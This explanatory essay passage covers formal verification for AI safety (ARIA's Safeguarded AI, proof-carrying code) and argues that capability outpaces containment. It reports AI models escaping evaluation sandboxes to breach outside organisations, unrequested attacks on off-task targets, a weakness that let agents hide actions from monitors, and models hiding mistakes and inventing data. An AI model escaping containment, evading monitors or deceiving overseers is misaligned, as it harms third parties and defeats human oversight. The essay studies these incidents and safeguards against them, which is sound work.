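A network that adjusts the batteries every second is harder to check, because each action changes the situation for the next one. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann suggests using neural certificates for such controllers. The classical version is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the system is where it should be, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If d is the distance from 50 Hz, d² might work. If a checker can show that the controller removes at least a fifth of d each second, then d² falls by at least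 36 percent each second, and an error of 0.6 Hz shrinks to less than 0.07 Hz within ten seconds. A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, so nobody could guess the right function. Researchers train a neural network to find one, and a small trusted program checks it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the world model with what happens, and a trustworthy backup controller that takes over if the two differ. This is much like Sha's Simplex architecture, except that this monitor checks for errors in the model as well as for danger.

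### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the three parts by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
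| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with proofs that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks recognise some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI composes from human-audited parts | Automated search that also uses internal states |
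| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They regard only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The tests that AI companies run on their models mostly fall at level 4 or below.

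Parts of the same system can be at different levels. In the grid example, the frequency equation might reach level 4 because it follows from the physics of rotating masses, but a demand forecast learned from past data might be at level 2. The specification is at level 3 and the verifier at level 9. The strongest option for the world model is to use none. The seL4 isolation proofs come close to this, because they hold for any program and so don't have to predict what a program will do.

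The proposal's examples range from translating C programs into Rust to stabilising the climate. Another is a system that screens DNA orders and verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Its world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which covers a large part of biology and medicine.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

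Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made a bolder claim, that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Their plan rests on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. It works like this:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a specification for the programs it may run.
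2. A supplier sends a program together with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small checker on the computer tests the proof against that program, which runs only if the proof is valid.

The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier, which can be an AI system. The checker can be tiny; one for the proof language Metamath has 300 lines of Python. The computer can also record which proofs it has checked, so it only has to check each program once.

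Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this check into AI chips, drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous equipment. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders its DNA from a laboratory and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the chips wouldn't run an uncertified design program, the synthesiser wouldn't make the DNA without a proof of safety, and the drones wouldn't take off without one. AI chips could also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut them down.

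The AI itself would mostly be ordinary code instead of a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are valuable because they can learn, and that once training has found a good method, ordinary code could carry it out. An AI system might write this code directly, or researchers might extract it from a network's weights. But so far researchers can explain only fragments of a large language model, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks.

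Their argument that this is the only path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is fair for a computer with a complete description and a finite number of states. For the physical world, the missing proof might only mean that the axioms are too weak to rule out a violation that can't happen in reality.

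### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to turn the idea into working systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. It originally had three parts: a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to help experts build the models and train verifiable systems; and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. The result would be a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system's output take effect only after verification. Ammann explains that ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would also build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

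ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. The call for proposals (ARIA, 2025) scheduled this work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, with applications due by 1 October 2025. Within two months, ARIA had changed its plan. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the decision to the speed of progress in frontier AI. If general-purpose models were going to be good enough to do the work, it made more sense to build tools for them than to train specialised models, so the £18 million went to the tools.

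ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had depended partly on the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA now rejects. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The existing application projects are continuing to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

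Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser. Her revised plan, from May 2026, keeps the 2027 end date and is divided into tools and applications. It compares the common modelling language to Codd's relational model, which gave very different databases one foundation. ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while another team attacks the results. ARIA has not yet announced who won funding in the previous round.

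This change is little evidence about whether the method would work on a power grid, since ARIA stopped before anyone had seriously tried it there. But the programme has moved to software, where world models are easiest to write because people made the rules that software follows. Dalrymple's own views have changed more than the programme has. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he discusses his turn towards moral realism as a route to aligned AI and his estimate of the chance that AI leads to disaster, which he has lowered to 5 percent.

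### The case against

In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cited figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions had failed and that software accounted for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

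His main example was a DNA synthesiser with a proof that its products are harmless. Biology has no complete set of rules from which to derive this, so he thought a precise prediction would require simulating a virus and a human body together for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

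Even a perfect simulation needs the starting state of whatever it simulates. Google researchers and their colleagues spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The work produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Society is at least as hard to describe. Dickson pointed out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so a proof that a chatbot never spreads misinformation would have to cover what readers do with its answers.

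He also considered the guarantees fragile. A buyer can check a proof about a synthesiser's design but can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches that design down to the last transistor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to inspect the machine it runs on.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes some of the same objections. He maintains Hypothesis, a program that tests software with generated inputs and has about a million users, and says he likes formal verification. But he considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large to verify usefully, especially since a proof about exact numbers may not apply to a computer's rounded ones. He argues that world models only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather that person spent the time working out directly what could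 go wrong. He thinks a synthesiser that proves DNA safe would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A 2019 power cut in Britain is a real example of a model that didn't match the world. On 9 August the grid operator held about 1 gigawatt in reserve, enough for the largest single failure it expected. After a lightning strike, two large power plants and many small generators disconnected within about a minute and a half, and the grid lost nearly 1.9 gigawatts. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers. A proof that the grid could survive any loss of up to 1 gigawatt could have been valid that afternoon, but it wouldn't have covered a loss this large.

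Another critic, replying to Omohundro, showed that proving safety can be difficult even before anyone models physics. Suppose a program sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown flaw in someone else's database. A programmer might be able to prove that the program itself can't crash, but to prove that it harms nobody else, they would have to describe every system it might contact, including bugs nobody has found.

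### What the replies achieve

Omohundro gave Dickson the usual reply to the impossibility theorems, that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. That approach works well for software, computer chips and locks, but much less well for viruses, human bodies and elections, which engineers did not design.

Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier doubt from Ben Goertzel that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise it. Omohundro's position seems stronger, because a revision would be unlikely to change how a grid behaves. The greater difficulty is deriving anything useful from the basic laws. One critic remarked that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen ice could not even work out the details of how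 water freezes. Engineers rely instead on models fitted to measurements, which are good where somebody has measured and uncertain elsewhere.

A more promising reply is to prove less. Dickson's objection was a fair response to Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted design programs to produce only what was "provably safe for humans". But Dalrymple and colleagues also mention synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The rule might be that the machine never produces a sequence containing any 50-letter stretch from a list of dangerous genomes. A computer can check this by comparing text, without simulating human bodies. Because DNA has four letters, there are 4^50 (about 10^30) possible stretches, so an unrelated sequence would almost never match by chance. The proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen, or one that somebody assembled from shorter pieces, but the rule would still make the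 best-known routes harder. Nor would the proof limit the risk from every possible sequence, as their own DNA example requires.

A world model can also be cautious instead of precise, allowing for everything people might do within some range rather than predicting what they will do. The grid model, for instance, could let demand rise at any rate up to the fastest ever recorded, plus a margin. The verifier then accepts a plan only if it works in every such case. A wider range makes the guarantee safer but leads the verifier to reject more good plans. For a car on a busy street, it might reject every plan.

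Dalrymple and colleagues offer a formula for the remaining doubt. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

For a grid with hourly steps, n is 8,760 over a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is about 99.1 percent. If ε is one in 10,000, it is about 42 percent. Making this doubt visible helps a regulator, but nobody can prove the value of ε. It has to come from experience, which can be a poor guide when an attacker is looking for the model's mistakes.

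They also argue that an AI system capable of taking over would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. That doesn't quite follow, because the AI would need to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it might approve. The AI's own model may also be in a form that people can't audit.

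Restricting the task helps with several of these difficulties. An AI system that only schedules power stations needs no model of human biology, and a plan that lasts an hour gives operators a chance to correct the model before the next one. Hatfield-Dodds noted that anyone can turn a safe AI "tool" into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action. Verifying each plan answers this worry, because every action in the grid example still has to pass the verifier. His objection is stronger against proposals to replace general AI with verified software, which he doubts would be competitive at the things machine learning does best.

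Dickson's point about the machine on the bench remains unresolved. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, but someone still has to confirm that the manufacturer built the right machine. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem in ARIA's 2026 plan, since outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not another.

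### Better provers and the same world

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected language models to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. He thought this would lead to a flood of applications in safety and elsewhere. The forecast about theorem proving looks about right, given that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, though it was following a published proof. The applications so far have been mainly in software, such as the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries. Nothing comparable has appeared for the synthesisers and drones in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario.

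One of Dickson's arguments is weaker as a result. He reasoned that proofs about drones or DNA machines would be so valuable that examples would already exist if such proofs were practical. The same reasoning would have ruled out the no-crash proofs, which would have been valuable for years before anyone could afford the labour to write them. Better provers also make it cheaper to check thousands of grid plans a day.

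Dickson had expected AI to help with the proofs, though, and his doubts were mainly about models, measurements and specifications. AI can draft a world model too, but a prover can't check whether the draft is true. Suppose two models of a new virus fit all the existing data, but one predicts a mild cough and the other a deadly disease. A prover could work out the consequences of both in seconds, but that would give no reason to prefer either. Grid engineers can settle a similar disagreement about stored energy by watching how fast the frequency falls the next time a power station fails, but the equivalent test for the virus would mean infecting people.

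## The argument that capability must not outrun containment

Provers have improved much faster than world models. Some people see the same imbalance in AI as a whole, where capability seems to be growing faster than anyone's grounds for trusting the limits around it. Their argument runs:

1. Training can make an AI system more capable without anyone understanding it better.
2. Assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system or a boundary will behave as required, grows only with understanding and effort.
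3. A boundary is trustworthy only against abilities that someone has assured it against.
4. Therefore, if developers raise capability and change nothing else, a breach becomes more likely.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a model's new abilities include some that help it get past boundaries, since a model that got better only at translating poetry would be no more likely to escape. This assumption seems true of general-purpose models. Successive Claude models, for instance, have become much better at finding bugs. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a similar change between two OpenAI models. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute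 tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and these percentages reflect willingness as well as ability.

### Capability without understanding

The claim about training comes from the AI company Conjecture. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) argue that AI has "decoupled" what a system can do from what people understand about it. They say that in most engineering, understanding limits capability. Their examples of good practice include Unix, Codd's relational model and the type system of the programming language ML, which all gave programmers better ways to manage complexity. Programmers who keep adding features without managing complexity reach a point where every change breaks something else. Leahy and Alfour call this software senescence and consider it a mercy, because it stops bad software from growing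 forever. Someone training a neural network, however, can get more capability by adding data and computing power, without understanding the system any better.

Their own example of bad software weakens the contrast. They retell a former Oracle programmer's account of a database with millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. After each change, the programmers run millions of tests, which takes days, and then adjust settings until the failures go away. So people have also extended ordinary software beyond their understanding. The difference is one of degree. Oracle's programmers could read any line they suspected and test a part by itself, and the slow progress was itself a warning.

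Some recent evidence supports the claim. Leading models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading this text is one of the few ways reviewers can check a model for signs of trouble. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra was also the more capable of the two. A single pair of models doesn't establish Leahy and Alfour's stronger claim that people generally lose understanding as capability grows, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim.

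Leahy and Alfour's remedy is to add capability in parts that people can read. They admire Voyager, in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them in later ones. It stored what it learned as code that anyone could inspect or delete, but the code soon became untidy, with separate programs for tasks as narrow as catching five fish. Leahy and Alfour also want "empty" language models, which would learn general patterns first and facts later, one at a time, so that developers could watch how each fact affects the rest. They found this too expensive to pursue. Conjecture sells tools for this way of working, but the leading models of 2026 still come from training on enormous amounts of data.

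### How much room a boundary has

A breach that becomes "more likely" might go from one chance in a billion to two in a billion. Whether that matters depends on how much more capable a model could get before its boundary became unreliable, and how soon it will reach that point.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later, so the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. If the Opus 4.5 figure is reduced by the full 20 percent, the doubling time is 4.3 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber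 capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at an 80 percent success rate.

Most of METR's tasks are software problems that a program can score, so the results may not carry over to messier work. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models reached that mark in the spring of 2026, so the measurements become unreliable at the levels of capability that matter most to the argument.

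Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ability to get past boundaries doubles every four months, and that a team has assured its boundary against a model four times as capable as the current one. The margin is two doublings, which lasts eight months. If the team keeps improving the boundary, so that the level it can withstand doubles every S months, the margin lasts

2 / (1/4 − 1/S) months

| Level the boundary withstands doubles every | Margin lasts |
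|---|---:|
| never | 8 months |
| 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 24 months |
| 4 months or less | indefinitely |

There is no unit for assurance, so nobody can say which row of the table describes AI companies today. The table also applies only to ordinary boundaries, not to anything that seL4's theorems cover.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* says the models gained internet access, exploited vulnerabilities and reached limited private data. OpenAI calls this its most severe incident of the kind, and blames such incidents on insufficient security controls and on models that advanced faster than it had expected. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models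 had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Google and Meta have also reported escapes.

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to stepping in when capabilities began to outpace its ability to make them safe. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, by six weeks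 for its new advanced models. It told reporters that the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries an investigation by *The New York Times*, gives a less flattering explanation of the breaches. It reports that two employees had warned months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, called the breaches partly "an OpenAI-specific problem" caused by very bad security, though he added that other companies were not much better.

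If he is right, the breaches are good evidence that assurance takes effort but weak evidence that capable models defeat careful boundaries. OpenAI's repairs provide better evidence on the second point. During the September pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of the environments it had been strengthening. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents found misconfigured services and unknown flaws in open-source software, and used them to escape and reach the internet.

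One flaw the exercise uncovered was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February without anyone knowing that it created a security hole, but they hadn't released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that had configured all its own systems correctly could still have been running the faulty code.

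OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This matters because the company now relies on several layers of protection. If a sandbox fails in 1 percent of attempts, the monitor misses 1 percent of escapes, and the two failures are independent, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds unseen.

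An agent skilled enough to defeat a sandbox might also be able to defeat the monitor. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

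OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It also holds that, for now, they should train such models without live internet access.

### How a safety case differs from a proof

OpenAI has also changed its view of what should happen before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) states that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

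For a training run, the main claim might be that the run won't harm anyone outside the company. Supporting claims might be that agents can't reach the internet, and that if one did, staff would stop it before it could do much damage. Each claim needs evidence, such as a proof about the network rules, the results of attempted break-outs, or a timed drill.

Unlike a proof, which the kernel of a proof assistant can check and which stays valid if it is valid now, a safety case depends on people's judgment, and new facts can overturn it. For example, the discovery of the Brotli flaw could undermine the claim about the internet even if everyone had reasoned well from what they knew. But a safety case can address questions that proof can't settle, such as whether staff respond quickly enough. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If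 the alert is among the most serious, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A safety case would have to explain why an agent can't do serious harm in that hour.

A proof can be part of a safety case, which then has to justify the proof's trusted base, including the hardware and the settings. A poor safety case can be accepted if everyone already believes its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

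OpenAI's guidelines try to guard against this. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery invalidates the case.

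The idea that developers should stop when their safeguards fall short is older. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in early company policies, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covered models it had released, and only some internal uses. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing two months later. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move to its next stage.

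OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Each new AI model can have abilities that the previous safety case did not cover, whereas an airliner's design changes slowly over decades of service.

### A shared limit on capability

In November OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. Pachocki called for shared limits that developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. He didn't say what the first limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards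 before crossing each new threshold. The requirements for the first threshold would concern how reliably people can monitor a model.

A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

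A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Pachocki accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "bookshop" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into "book" and "shop" and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has a perplexity of 4.

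Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Objections

Hoare's history credits testing, careful management and repair with making ordinary software reliable without much rigour, but these may not be enough for AI. His reasoning about rare errors assumed that nobody was looking for them, and OpenAI's agents were looking. Learning from mistakes also requires mistakes that people can recover from. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the next incident might do more damage. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi accepts that learning from mistakes can work if developers use each incident to find the underlying problem,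 but not as a long-term plan if they patch each symptom while their models keep trying to get round restrictions.

A better objection is that AI also speeds up assurance. Language models now write proofs that would once have taken years, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, so that its safeguards can grow with capability. That could move a company to the bottom row of the earlier table. Developers also have access to each model before outside attackers do.

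Agents that search for flaws, however, can't show that none remain, and proofs still need someone to state the right property. A developer that tests a boundary with its strongest model also has to run that model inside a boundary that hasn't yet passed the test. OpenAI's guidelines suggest doing a safety analysis first, then testing with versions of a model saved partway through training. This should reduce the danger, since an unfinished model is usually less capable. Still, the objection shows that rising capability need not make breaches more likely, as long as developers use enough of it for assurance.

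Strict containment can also make a model less useful. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing, those models can do about 83 percent (1/1.2) of the work they could do unmonitored. The effect of isolation depends much more on the task. An agent that proves theorems needs little more than a proof checker and can work on an isolated machine, while a coding assistant has to read its user's files and often needs the network. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing during training, and more on alignment (making models behave as people intend) as the models gain access to the world. That is sensible commercially, but it means containment is loosest when the most people are using the model.

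One company's caution doesn't bind the others. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was that "we may adjust our requirements", as AiNews quotes it, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had really changed. A short pause loses a company fairly little ground. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps going gains about 8 percent in two weeks, but almost triples its capability in six months. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants common standards partly so that careful developers don't lose ground, which is also a reason to read its proposal with some caution. The Trump administration and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg oppose a slowdown. Although these pressures don't make an unprepared boundary any safer, they make it less likely that every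 company will wait until its own is ready.

Finally, containment does not prevent harm from bad advice that people choose to follow. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models hid their mistakes and invented missing historical data. An investor who relied on the invented figures could lose money even if containment never failed. This does not refute the argument, which concerns only breaches, but it does mean that preventing breaches is not enough to make AI safe. People can check some advice separately before acting on it, such as a plan for a power grid or a proof in Lean, but a doctor who asks about an unusual combination of drugs has no comparable way to check the answer.
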